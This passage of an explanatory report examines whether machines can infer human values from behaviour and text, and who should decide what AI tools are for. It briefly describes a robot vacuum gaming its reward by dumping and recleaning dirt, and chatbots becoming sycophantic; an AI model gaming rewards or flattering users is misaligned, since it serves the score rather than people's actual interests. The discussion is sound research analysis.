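# Whether machines can identify human values, and who should control the purposes of tools

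## Values, preferences, tools and agents: the questions and their terms

Since computers first began to learn from experience, people have argued about whether a machine could work out, from what humans do and write, that they value things like love, joy, creativity and peace. They have also argued about whether engineers should build tools to serve those ends. Some people regard artificial intelligence (AI) itself as a tool that serves somebody's purposes, while others regard it as an agent, perhaps a superhuman one, with goals of its own. Underlying all these disagreements is the question of who should have the authority to decide what such machines are for.

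A woman lives alone and is lonely. On four evenings out of five, she opens an app on her phone, either a chatbot or a feed of short videos, and stays on it until bedtime. On the fifth, she phones a friend. What does she value? What should the app be for? Who decides that: the woman, the company that runs the app, or somebody else?

### The terms

A preference is a ranking of one option over another, whatever the reason. On four evenings the woman preferred the app to the phone call, if only because the friend might have been busy. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for a preference they infer from what someone does rather than what she says.

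A value is something a person holds to be worth pursuing or honouring, and can cite as a reason. If someone asked the woman why she phoned, she might answer that friendship matters to her, and that would be a value. If she explained using the app by saying that she was tired, she would be giving a cause for her choice without claiming that it was worth anything. She might also defend using the app, perhaps because the chatbot is good company when her friends are asleep. If she still approves of her evenings after thinking them over, her choice has what philosophers call reflective endorsement.

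People draw the line between value and preference in different places. The systems theorist Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defines values as "systematic preferences", the criteria by which people consistently choose some options over others. On that definition, a choice made four evenings in five starts to look like a value. The economists Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, note that philosophers separate value, desire, preference, well-being and the good life, but expect the differences to be small in their own surveys. That assumption is reasonable when the question is whether a parent would rather have healthier children or more prestige, but much less reasonable for the woman with the phone, whose habits and reasons may conflict.

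An end is something a person wants for its own sake, and a means is something she wants for what it brings about. The phone is a means. Companionship could be either, since she may want it for itself or only to get through the evening. A tool's purpose is the end that people make it or use it to serve, and its maker and user can have different purposes. The firm that made the app may have done so to sell advertising, while the woman uses it to feel less alone.

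A tool is something whose makers or users set its purposes. An agent is a system that selects actions in pursuit of goals, though people dispute whether doing so requires intention or experience. An object can be both under these definitions. For example, a feed that picks each next video to keep a viewer watching is an agent because it selects actions in pursuit of a goal, and a tool because the company that made it set that goal.

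This report distinguishes describing what people value from saying what is worth valuing. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) includes power among ten basic values found across cultures, and defines it partly as dominance over people and resources. Schwartz, a psychologist, is reporting that people value power, not recommending that they should. What people value also changes with their circumstances. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* says that people tend to upgrade the values they can easily attain and downgrade the ones they can't, except that material well-being and security matter more to people who lack them. So if the woman's friends moved away, she might after some years rate friendship lower than she does now, and an accurate description would record the change. It is a separate question whether she would be flourishing, meaning that her life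 as a whole was going well in its relationships, meaning and character as well as its pleasures. Philosophers disagree about whether any amount of description could answer that question.

### Wiener's warning

The best-known early statement of the problem comes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose book *Cybernetics* had dealt with control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it.

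Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. The simplest version scored each possible move by weighting factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then played the move with the highest score. A learning version also stopped from time to time to review past games and adjust the weights to fit the games that ended in wins. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. The program's purpose was still to win at checkers, but the programmer could no longer foresee how it would do so.

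Wiener thought that the speed of machines made this worse, because people might in principle come to understand any machine they built, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for victory in the game differ from what people actually want for their country, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive. Engineers today would call the scoring rule a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose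 which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Besides the obvious question of which purpose "we" really desire, that sentence raises the question of who "we" are. This second question hardly comes up in the bottle factory, because there is one owner and he wants to stay solvent. In the war game, "we" means a whole country, whose citizens may disagree about what they would fight for.

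The app example mainly raises the second question, who decides the machine's purpose. Suppose the company wants the woman to spend as many minutes as possible on the app, and its engineers build exactly that. The app then has the purpose the company really desires, so from the company's side it meets Wiener's test. The woman may still lose the evenings she would have spent talking to her friend. More careful engineering would not help her, because the engineers made no mistake. Putting her in charge of the app would settle who decides, but not what she wants from it, which could be distraction tonight or fewer lonely nights next year.

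Wiener also saw that the distinction between tool and agent might not hold. He compared the intelligent machine to a slave whose master wants him both clever and obedient, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He did not need to suppose that machines would be wiser or even more intelligent than people, because machines often outdid people at particular tasks without being either. "Superhuman" can mean only being better than people at many tasks. It can also mean having more of the qualities that people prize, such as wisdom or kindness. Beating its programmer at checkers does not show that a program is superhuman in this second sense.

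### What people name when someone asks them

The simplest way to find out what people value is to ask them, and psychologists have mostly done so with lists. Milton Rokeach, who made one of the most widely used lists, had people rank two sets of 18 values, terminal and instrumental, by importance. The *Instrumental and Terminal Values Worksheet* (2017), a classroom exercise adapted from his work, describes terminal values as desirable regardless of their further consequences and instrumental values as desirable only because of those consequences. These are close to ends and means. Schwartz objects that Rokeach left out important values, such as tradition and power, and had no theory to guide his selection. He also sees no good reason to count ways of behaving as values in addition to the goals they promote.

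Schwartz derives ten basic values from three requirements he takes to be universal: the needs of people as biological organisms, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. The values are power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Respondents rate several dozen more specific items as guiding principles in their lives. Schwartz supports the scheme with data from 210 samples in 67 countries. In 18 countries, local researchers added items they thought were missing, and the analysis revealed no eleventh basic value, though Schwartz grants that nobody can test definitively whether such a list is complete. He also holds that the values conflict within one person. Pursuing novelty, for instance, tends to undermine tradition. So the woman need not be confused about how she spends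 her evenings, because she may care about both amusement and her friend but have only one evening at a time to spend.

An open question lets people say what they value without choosing from a list. For *What Makes Life Meaningful?*, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center surveyed 18,850 adults in 17 advanced economies between February and May 2021. In 16 of them, interviewers asked by phone, "What aspects of your life do you currently find meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying?" Americans answered a slightly longer version online. Family came first in 14 of the 17 places, and in the median place 38% of adults mentioned it, according to Pew's chapter on relationships. Work was among the top three answers in most places, but the share who named it ranged from 43% in Italy to 6% in South Korea. Material well-being came first in South Korea, health in Spain, and society and its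 institutions in Taiwan. Friends and community were mentioned by 28% of adults in Australia and no more than 10% in any of the East Asian places surveyed.

Those percentages need careful reading because 23% of respondents in the United States gave no usable answer, against 1% in Spain, and at least half of South Koreans and Japanese named only one thing. Pew's researchers therefore emphasized how the answers ranked as well as their percentages.

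Love, joy, creativity and peace fare very differently from one instrument to another:

| | Rokeach's list, as adapted in the *Instrumental and Terminal Values Worksheet* | Ten basic values and their items, from Schwartz | Coding rules for open answers, from Pew Research Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | "Mature love" is an end; "loving" is a means | Not among the items that represent the ten values | "Being in love" counts under partners; "live with love" is a general positive remark |
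| Joy | "Happiness" and "pleasure" are ends; "cheerful" is a means | "Pleasure" and "enjoying life" come under hedonism | "Being happy" is a general positive remark; "having fun" is a hobby |
| Creativity | "Imaginative" is a means | An item under self-direction | No category; painting and playing music are hobbies |
| Peace | "A world at peace" and "inner harmony" are ends | "A world at peace" comes under universalism | No category |

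Schwartz's table of ten values does not list love, but the Common Cause Foundation's (2023) map of his items includes both mature love and inner harmony. Love's absence from the table suggests that it does not fit neatly under any one of the motives he distinguishes, not that people do not care about it.

The Pew results should be read with similar caution. Only 4% of people in the median place mentioned a spouse or partner, but many of the 38% who mentioned their families were surely talking about love. The question was also about people's own lives at that moment, so someone who longed for world peace had little reason to mention it. The results also depend on how researchers design the categories. Creative activities do appear as a topic in Pew Research Center's *Where Americans Find Meaning in Life* (2018), an earlier survey of Americans alone, and were among the more commonly mentioned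 ones.

Benjamin and colleagues had 896 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rate their lives from 0 to 100 on 126 "aspects", such as not being lonely and feeling happy. The respondents then chose between small changes, such as four more points on one aspect or five more on another. Someone who takes two points of health over six points of status values a point of health at more than three points of status. Benjamin and colleagues used 574,282 such choices to estimate what one extra point of each aspect is worth. Family, money and health ranked highest. Among parents, a point of their children's health was worth about 67 times a point of the average aspect, while happiness and life satisfaction were worth about twice the average or a little less. Work ranked lower than Pew's results would suggest, and global public goods, which would include a world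 at peace, ranked near the bottom.

The sample does not represent the American population. The method also measures what people want more of, given what they already have, so a person with plenty of peace and little money will choose more money. Still, the rankings agreed closely with how important people said each aspect was when asked directly (a correlation of 0.84). The surveys make it hard to claim that love, joy, creativity and peace are what people most value. People most consistently name family, usually followed closely by health and material security. Many people do care about love, joy, creativity and peace, but the order in which they rank them depends a good deal on how the researcher asks.

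### Why the questions come apart

Value learning means inferring what people want from data about them, so that a machine can act on it. A person can believe that value learning works and still deny that machines should choose anyone's purposes. Heylighen comes close to this position. He argues that large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, absorb human values implicitly from the text they learn from, but have no goals of their own and take their goals from what users ask of them. In *Get Your Why before AI*, the technology writer Danaylov (2024) argues for a general audience that technology is a means and cannot tell people what to do with their lives, which is compatible with Heylighen's view of what machines can learn.

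Conversely, a designer who doubts that any program can identify values might still want to build the app around friendship, because she can ask its users. A system can also be an agent when somebody else picks its goals, as the checkers program was.

If machines cannot tell what people value, that is a strong reason not to let them set purposes, but being able to tell would not be enough to justify letting them. Suppose the app correctly predicts that the woman will be glad tomorrow if she phones her friend tonight. It could shut itself down at nine o'clock, or mention the friend, or do neither unless she has asked for it. Which of these it may do depends on who has the right to set its purpose, and a better prediction does not give anyone that right.

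## The case that machines can learn values from choices and text

An app that predicted what would make the woman glad tomorrow would need to know what she values. People who are optimistic about value learning argue that a machine can learn much of what people care about from what they do and write. They expect that trying to write her values down as rules would fail, because people can't list everything they care about.

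Heylighen uses an ordinary purchase to show how hard it is to spell out human values. A shopper may care about a product's price, safety, looks, sustainability and bulk, how hard it is to get, and whether she wants to support the seller. Even if she stopped at 24 criteria, she would have to score the product on each one and decide whether sustainability counts three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. Heylighen adds that people apply most of their values without being aware of them, so they could not list them for a programmer.

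Short rules tend to leave out something important. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Demonstrations can work when rules are inadequate. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of driving, where it is hard to specify exactly how to trade off different aims but easy to watch a good driver do it.

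### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way, from the behaviour to the reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave three algorithms for doing this. The basic method works as follows:

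1. Engineers describe the situation as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the chance that each action leads to each possible next state.
2. The program records what the person does in each state. Researchers call this record the person's policy.
3. The program assumes that the policy is the best possible one under some reward function that it cannot see.
4. The program rules out every reward function under which a different policy would earn more.
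5. Many reward functions remain, including one that gives zero to everything, so the program needs a further rule for choosing among them. Early methods chose the one under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin.

Once the machine has a reward function, it can plan for situations where it has never seen the person act, which a machine that only copied her could not do.

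The computer scientist Stuart Russell has built a broader proposal on this idea. He thinks a machine should aim only to satisfy people's preferences, should start out uncertain about what those are, and should learn about them from what people do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include Russell, formulated the proposal mathematically. They note that a robot watching someone in the morning might learn that coffee is rewarding and try to get coffee for itself, when it should be trying to increase the person's reward. They also point out that someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where she keeps the spare supplies or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

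Their solution is a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and revises these probabilities each time it sees the human act.

In one example, the two players make paperclips and staples. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. If she thought only about her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she favours staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot learns that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

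Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task, using 500 random sets of reward parameters in each condition. The robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that simply collected as much reward as possible. Because an algorithm played the human, the tests show that teaching would help if people did it, but not whether they actually do.

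Unlike the human in this game, who knows her reward function from the start and never changes it, the lonely woman may be unsure what she wants from her evenings, and what she wants may change. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos et al., 2025) reviews 172 papers and concludes that researchers should think of alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. On that view, a machine that learned the woman's preferences correctly this year would still have to keep checking them.

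### One record, two opposite readings

People make mistakes, so most later methods drop the assumption that behaviour is optimal and assume instead that it is noisy. The usual formula is:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × R(a))

Here a is an action, such as opening the feed, and P(a) is the probability that the person takes it. R(a) is the reward, meaning how much she values the action or what it leads to. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. β (beta) measures how closely her choices follow her rewards. When β is zero she chooses at random, and when it is very large she almost always picks the option with the highest reward.

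The woman opens the feed on 80% of evenings and phones her friend on 20%. Dividing one probability by the other gives:

0.8 / 0.2 = 4 = exp(β × (R_feed − R_friend))

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives β × (R_feed − R_friend) = ln 4, which is about 1.39. Her behaviour determines this product, but not β or the difference R_feed − R_friend separately.

| Assumed β | R_feed − R_friend | What she values more |
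|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | The feed, by a smaller margin |
| 1 | 1.39 | The feed |
| −1 | −1.39 | Her friend |

The top two rows differ only in the units in which the machine measures her rewards, so the difference is harmless. The bottom row describes a person who tends to choose against her own interest, which reverses the answer. All three rows predict the same evenings, so watching her for ten years would give a more precise estimate of the 80% but would not show which row is right.

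The objection that a negative β is absurd relies on already knowing some of what people want. A person with a negative β would tend to walk into traffic and put her hand on the stove, which seems absurd because we know that people do not want to be run over or burned. It is less absurd to suppose that she chooses well in most of her life but badly when she is tired and holding a phone.

The robot's assumption about β matters even when β is positive. In a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot did best when it assumed a middling value. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what it sees. If it expects perfect behaviour, it cannot tell apart the many reward functions that share the same best path.

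### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem is much more general than the sign of β. They divide a person into a reward function, R, and a "planner", p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all of her rationality and biases. Then p(R) = π, where π is her policy. A machine can observe π and has to infer R from it.

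They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour anyway. So even a machine that could predict the woman's every action in every situation could not rule out any reward function. If it acts on a wrong guess, it can fall far short of the best result. Whatever the machine does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

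A natural response is that some of these explanations are silly and that a machine should prefer simple ones, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They then describe three explanations that are about as short as any can be. Applied to the woman, they are:

- She wants nothing at all, and behaves as she does regardless.
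- She wants exactly what she does at each moment, so the feed is best on the nights she opens it and the call is best on the nights she phones.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always makes the worst choice.

These explanations are short because a program can copy out her behaviour and add a line or two. A sensible explanation has to be longer because it must specify when each of her biases operates and how strongly. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include countless such details.

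Preferring simple explanations does not determine the sign of the reward function either. One can take any sensible explanation, reverse its reward function, and also reverse its planner (by changing β from 1 to −1) so that it pursues whatever the new reward function marks as bad. The resulting behaviour is the same, and the program is barely longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, given a reasonable programming language, the silly explanations are among the simplest. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex. In support, they point out that human judgements of rationality vary a lot and that people have long failed to find a simple theory of them.

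Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the machine needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as acting sensibly, that observation alone cannot supply. In the woman's case, engineers could assume that β is positive, which would mean she values the feed more. They could instead assume that her considered judgement, which may favour her friend, counts for more than what she does late at night. They could also assume that she makes specific, known kinds of mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work by Evans and colleagues that estimated a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. If the woman promises herself every morning that she will phone her friend, then opens the app at night, such a method could treat her opening the app as evidence of short-sightedness as well as a liking for videos.

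Looking inside a person's head would help less than one might expect. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds one unlikely pair of cards, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions. Reading the procedure in Alice's brain might show whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only to someone who already knew what each part represented. In practice, people would watch how Alice played other hands and again rely on assumptions about what people are like.

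The theorem also applies to humans trying to understand each other, and they often succeed, so it does not show that machines cannot learn values. If people understand each other's behaviour through shared assumptions, engineers could in principle give a machine the same assumptions. But a company that claimed to have learned the woman's preferences purely from her data would be wrong, because someone at the company would have chosen, knowingly or not, how to interpret that data.

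### Better models of how people choose

A badly chosen model can do damage. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the standard noisy-choice model fails when someone repeats the same mistake, because the machine treats the repetition as evidence of what the person wants. They also cite Milli and colleagues, who found that a machine with a wrong model of the human reward function can make disastrous decisions with high confidence. This matters for Russell's proposal because a machine's uncertainty protects people only while the truth is among the possibilities it considers.

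Later researchers have mostly looked for weaker or more realistic assumptions. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve the two-player game, which also let them relax the assumption that the human is rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human still taught and the robot still interpreted her actions as teaching. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, confirm that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward function. They offer a solution for problems with "entropy regularization", in which the person chooses according to a noisy formula like the one above, with a known amount of noise. Their result therefore assumes in advance how the person's choices depend on her values,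 which the woman's evenings leave open.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to learn named values as well as a single overall reward. The method starts with a list of values. It uses people's judgements about which of two options fits a value better to learn what that value means in a particular setting. It then uses people's overall preferences between options to learn how much weight they give to each value.

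Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a phone call scores 3 for friendship and 1 for amusement, while the feed scores 0 and 4. If the woman gave friendship a weight of 0.6 and amusement 0.4, the call would score 2.2 and the feed 1.6. With β set to 1 and only these two options, the noisy-choice formula predicts that she would phone about 65% of the time. Since she phones only 20% of the time, the method would give friendship a weight of about 0.27 and amusement about 0.73. These weights are more useful to engineers than a single number for each option, because they could use them to predict how she would respond to a dinner invitation. However, the method allows only positive weights, and it cannot show that she cares more about friendship but keeps failing to act on it.

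Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues sort people into groups, each with its own weights, rather than averaging everyone in a society together. More groups fit individuals better, but some may hardly differ, so the researchers also try to keep the groups distinct. They tested the method on real choices between train routes and examined whether the weights reflected travellers' stated purposes, such as shopping or business. Train routes are a sensible place to start because travellers have little reason to regret their choices. Even if the method works there, it might still fail for choices people do regret.

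The same team turned to individuals in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using sequences of decisions and giving each value its own reward function. They tested the method in simulations of firefighters and of drivers choosing routes through a road network inspired by Shanghai's. Researchers can know what simulated agents value and check the method's answer, which nobody can do for the woman. But the simulated agents also act mainly on their values, as the method assumes. In both projects, people supply the list of values, and the machine learns what those values mean and how much they count.

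All these methods produce a ranking or a set of weights, and some philosophers object that a ranking leaves out the reasons that make something a value. Studies that compare how people use technology with what they endorse are also relevant to how much to trust the rankings.

### What language models have learned

Text might supply some of the missing assumptions. People write about what they regret, what tempts them and what they think of each other's excuses, as well as what they did. A machine trained on thousands of complaints about evenings wasted on a phone has some evidence that the woman's 80% may not show what she cares about. Writing is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, and somebody has to assume that people mostly mean what they write. But people make that assumption about each other every day, and it is more modest than assuming that they mostly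 do what they value.

According to Heylighen, a large language model first learns to predict the next word in billions of texts, and in doing so picks up regularities in how people judge things. Its developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. He concludes that such models can imitate human value judgements remarkably closely when given a description of a situation.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, gave the best-known argument that this should change people's minds about how hard it is to specify human values. He was responding to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had written about a man who wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building. A genie that took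 the wish literally could throw her out of it, but the man also wanted her alive and unburned, along with many other things he never thought to mention. Another MIRI researcher, Nate Soares, had compared AI to the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods.

Barnett distinguishes three things a system might do with human values. It might understand them internally, where people can't access them. It might state them openly, so that people can ask whether an outcome is good and get a reliable answer. Or it might care about them, in the sense of acting to bring about good outcomes. He agrees that MIRI always expected advanced AI to understand human values. But he claims that MIRI thought stating them openly would also be hard, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could already do it nearly as well as an average person. He grants that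 this does not make a system care about the answers, and he does not say that the problem of stating values is completely solved.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligent machine to predict people's judgements. In his view, getting something into a machine's predictions is straightforward in theory, but getting it into the machine's preferences is hard. The complexity of human values makes it harder because there is more to get right. Another commenter pointed out that it takes very few words to tell a machine to phone a random person and ask what is good. Nobody thinks that instruction would make a powerful machine safe, so it is unclear why an instruction to ask GPT-4 would.

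Barnett's defenders answered that a person on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision. One of them asked how anyone could know that a model merely predicts human preferences and does not have them. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might only be predicting human morality without caring about it, but he thinks it more plausible that its good behaviour in training has carried over to new situations, as it might in a person.

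The two sides disagree less about what GPT-4 could do than about how much that helps. Barnett's narrower claim is strong for ordinary questions, where a person can describe a situation to a language model and get a sensible judgement without anyone having written down the rules. If the woman described her evenings to a chatbot, it could probably answer that she might be happier if she phoned her friend more often. But a correct answer is weak evidence that the chatbot would then encourage her to log off.

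Heylighen more recently gave a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on superintelligence. He argues that the models have no goals of their own because they have no life to maintain. Developers and users select them for being useful and pleasing, which can make them sycophantic. So a chatbot could know what would be good for the woman and still tell her what she wants to hear. Heylighen argues from how these systems are built and reports no experiment. He and Yudkowsky hold very different views about how dangerous AI is, but they agree that having learned values is different from applying them.

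Language models are broader than the methods that learn named values, but harder to inspect. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues observe that training on human feedback implicitly combines many people's preferences, and that the resulting rewards are not generally tied to particular values. An engineer can look up the weight that their own method gives to friendship, but she can examine a chatbot's values only by asking it questions and reading its answers.

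### What people would want on reflection

Barnett sets the standard at the judgement of an ordinary person. Yudkowsky has described a much more ambitious target, coherent extrapolated volition, in which a machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would then act on the wishes those people would largely share. Barnett reads this as an ideal to hope for once every other problem is solved, not as the minimum needed to avoid disaster. He cites Yudkowsky's later statement that current techniques cannot promise even that a powerful AI won't kill everyone.

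Yudkowsky's proposal resembles reflective endorsement, but reflective endorsement requires the woman to think about her evenings and reach a view. Under his proposal, the machine would predict the view a better-informed version of her would reach. It might predict that she would choose her friend if she could see how the next ten years would go either way, or that she would keep the chatbot and drop the videos.

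Nobody can observe that better-informed woman, so the machine would have to extrapolate from the actual woman's evenings, messages and second thoughts. It would also need a way to tell which changes to her thinking were improvements. Learning more about loneliness is probably an improvement. Growing used to living alone might be an improvement or a loss, and her past behaviour does not show which.

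## The case for asking people about their reasons

Yudkowsky's machine would have to imagine a better-informed version of the woman, whom nobody can interview. Some philosophers and AI researchers think value learning should start instead by interviewing the actual woman. In their view, values are reasons, and people can usually put their reasons into words if asked the right questions. A machine that only watches how she spends her evenings misses things she could have explained in fifteen minutes.

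### Strong evaluation

The view owes much to the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. According to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), Taylor held that people not only want some things more than others but also use their values as a language for judging their options, so that one choice seems noble and another mundane, or one beautiful and another drab. Taylor calls this strong evaluation. If the woman thinks that neglecting her friend would be shabby, she is making a strong evaluation, and she may do so even on the evenings when she opens the feed.

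Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental", which rules out anything that matters only as a means. The woman may consider whether her friend is still awake and whether she can be honest with her, but a machine can learn what she cares about only from the second consideration.

The definition also excludes single words. Klingefjord and colleagues describe three values that people might call honesty: matching one's claims to the evidence, choosing words so that the other person understands them correctly, and speaking in a way that feels true to oneself. Two people who both rank honesty first in a survey could therefore want quite different behaviour from a chatbot.

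### What a ranking leaves out

In 2024 the computer scientist Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticised the reliance on rankings and scores, which they call the "preferentist" approach. They found three assumptions behind it, according to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026): that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible, and that fitting AI to preference data is a sound way to make it safe.

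*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends Zhi-Xuan's earlier critique. It objects first that a ranking mixes values with everything else that affects behaviour, including addiction, social pressure and passing fads. More information about users' values is then lost as it moves through a company. A user wants meaningful connection, the feed's software records engagement, managers see daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue.

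Their other main objection is that a ranking leaves out people's reasons. It can show that a man puts his health first, but not that he does so to be there for his children. Reasons matter when people disagree. One group may want free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another, which puts dignity and safety first, wants limits on harmful speech. The groups can argue about these reasons, and one may change its mind. A program that stores only the two rankings cannot distinguish their dispute from a difference in taste.

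Economists have long known about the first problem, and some discard choices made under conditions such as addiction, or correct choices for known biases. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone still has to decide which conditions disqualify a choice, and that preferences cannot settle this. Armstrong and Mindermann reached much the same conclusion from their theorem about behaviour. An engineer could include reasons in a ranking by treating "phoning because she misses her friend" and "phoning because she feels guilty" as separate options and having the woman rank both. Edelman and colleagues accept that rankings could store reasons this way, but object that the number of options would become impractically large.

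A company can also write values down in ordinary sentences and rely on a language model to interpret them. Edelman and colleagues think this is too loose. They propose "thick" accounts of value, which record the reasons, context and social meaning of a value in a definite structure.

| | Preferences | Values as text | Thick accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine stores | A ranking or a score | Sentences in no fixed form | A structured record with reasons and context |
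| Examples from Edelman and colleagues | Feeds that maximise engagement; training on people's ratings of answers | Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec, which rely on written principles | Values as the things people pay attention to when choosing |
| Weaknesses they name | Addiction looks like a real preference | Vague principles fail in new situations and need constant patching; slogans can take over | Mostly theoretical, with few working versions |
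| The woman's evenings | The feed beats her friend, four to one | "Friendship matters to me" | She phones because her friend notices when something is wrong |

The people who drew up this comparison favour the right-hand column, and three of them, Edelman, Lowe and Klingefjord, had already built the example in it. A thick account also needs a rule for what counts as a value, and that rule is as much an assumption about people as any correction for bias is. Edelman and colleagues compare the rule to a grammar, which limits what can be a sentence without determining what anyone says. Klingefjord and colleagues leave the decision to the person, so a criterion counts if she considers paying attention to it part of living well. If the woman thinks that about her conversations with the chatbot, they count too.

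### How common the assumption is

Smart and colleagues wanted to measure how often alignment researchers treat preferences as values. They chose four influential papers, each with more than 1,000 citations, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by number of citations and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defined value, whether it treated values as measurable, and whose values it had in mind.

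The reviewers found that 82% of the papers used preferences as a proxy for values, while 9% based values on principles. About 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, although 90% treated values as measurable. Two thirds of the papers described values in ways the reviewers judged thin, and 3% gave thick descriptions. Most papers (91%) did not identify the group of people whose values the AI should follow. Some researchers had stopped consulting people and instead had language models choose the better of two answers.

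The 82% describes only the research that grew out of the four starting papers, which is a large and important part of the field. Three of those papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so researchers who cite them are likely to be working with preferences. The question's only options were revealed preferences, prescribed principles and "not applicable", and a method that asks people for their reasons doesn't fit well under either of the first two.

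The reviewers' limited agreement is another reason to treat the exact numbers with caution. They agreed 85.5% of the time on the question about preferences, but when most papers get the same answer, two people will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.467 for this question, which is moderate. On thin and thick descriptions, the reviewers agreed only 52.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.239. It seems safe to say that most of these papers use preferences in place of values, but it is much less certain how few contain a thick account.

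Ouyang and colleagues, who wrote one of the four starting papers, acknowledged that their procedure fitted OpenAI's GPT-3 model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own paid raters and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

### Moral Graph Elicitation

Klingefjord and colleagues designed a method, Moral Graph Elicitation, that collects reasons instead. A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviews each participant about what ChatGPT should consider when answering a difficult question. In their trial, participants could choose a question from a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

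Suppose someone who is lonely in the evenings asks whether to keep chatting or ring a friend, and the woman takes part. She might begin with a slogan, such as "people should get off their phones". The chatbot would then ask what good thing the slogan is meant to protect, or what she paid attention to the last time she faced a similar choice. If she got stuck, it could ask for a story from her own life or about somebody she admires. It would also check that each thing she mentioned mattered to her in itself, which would exclude considerations such as whether her friend was awake.

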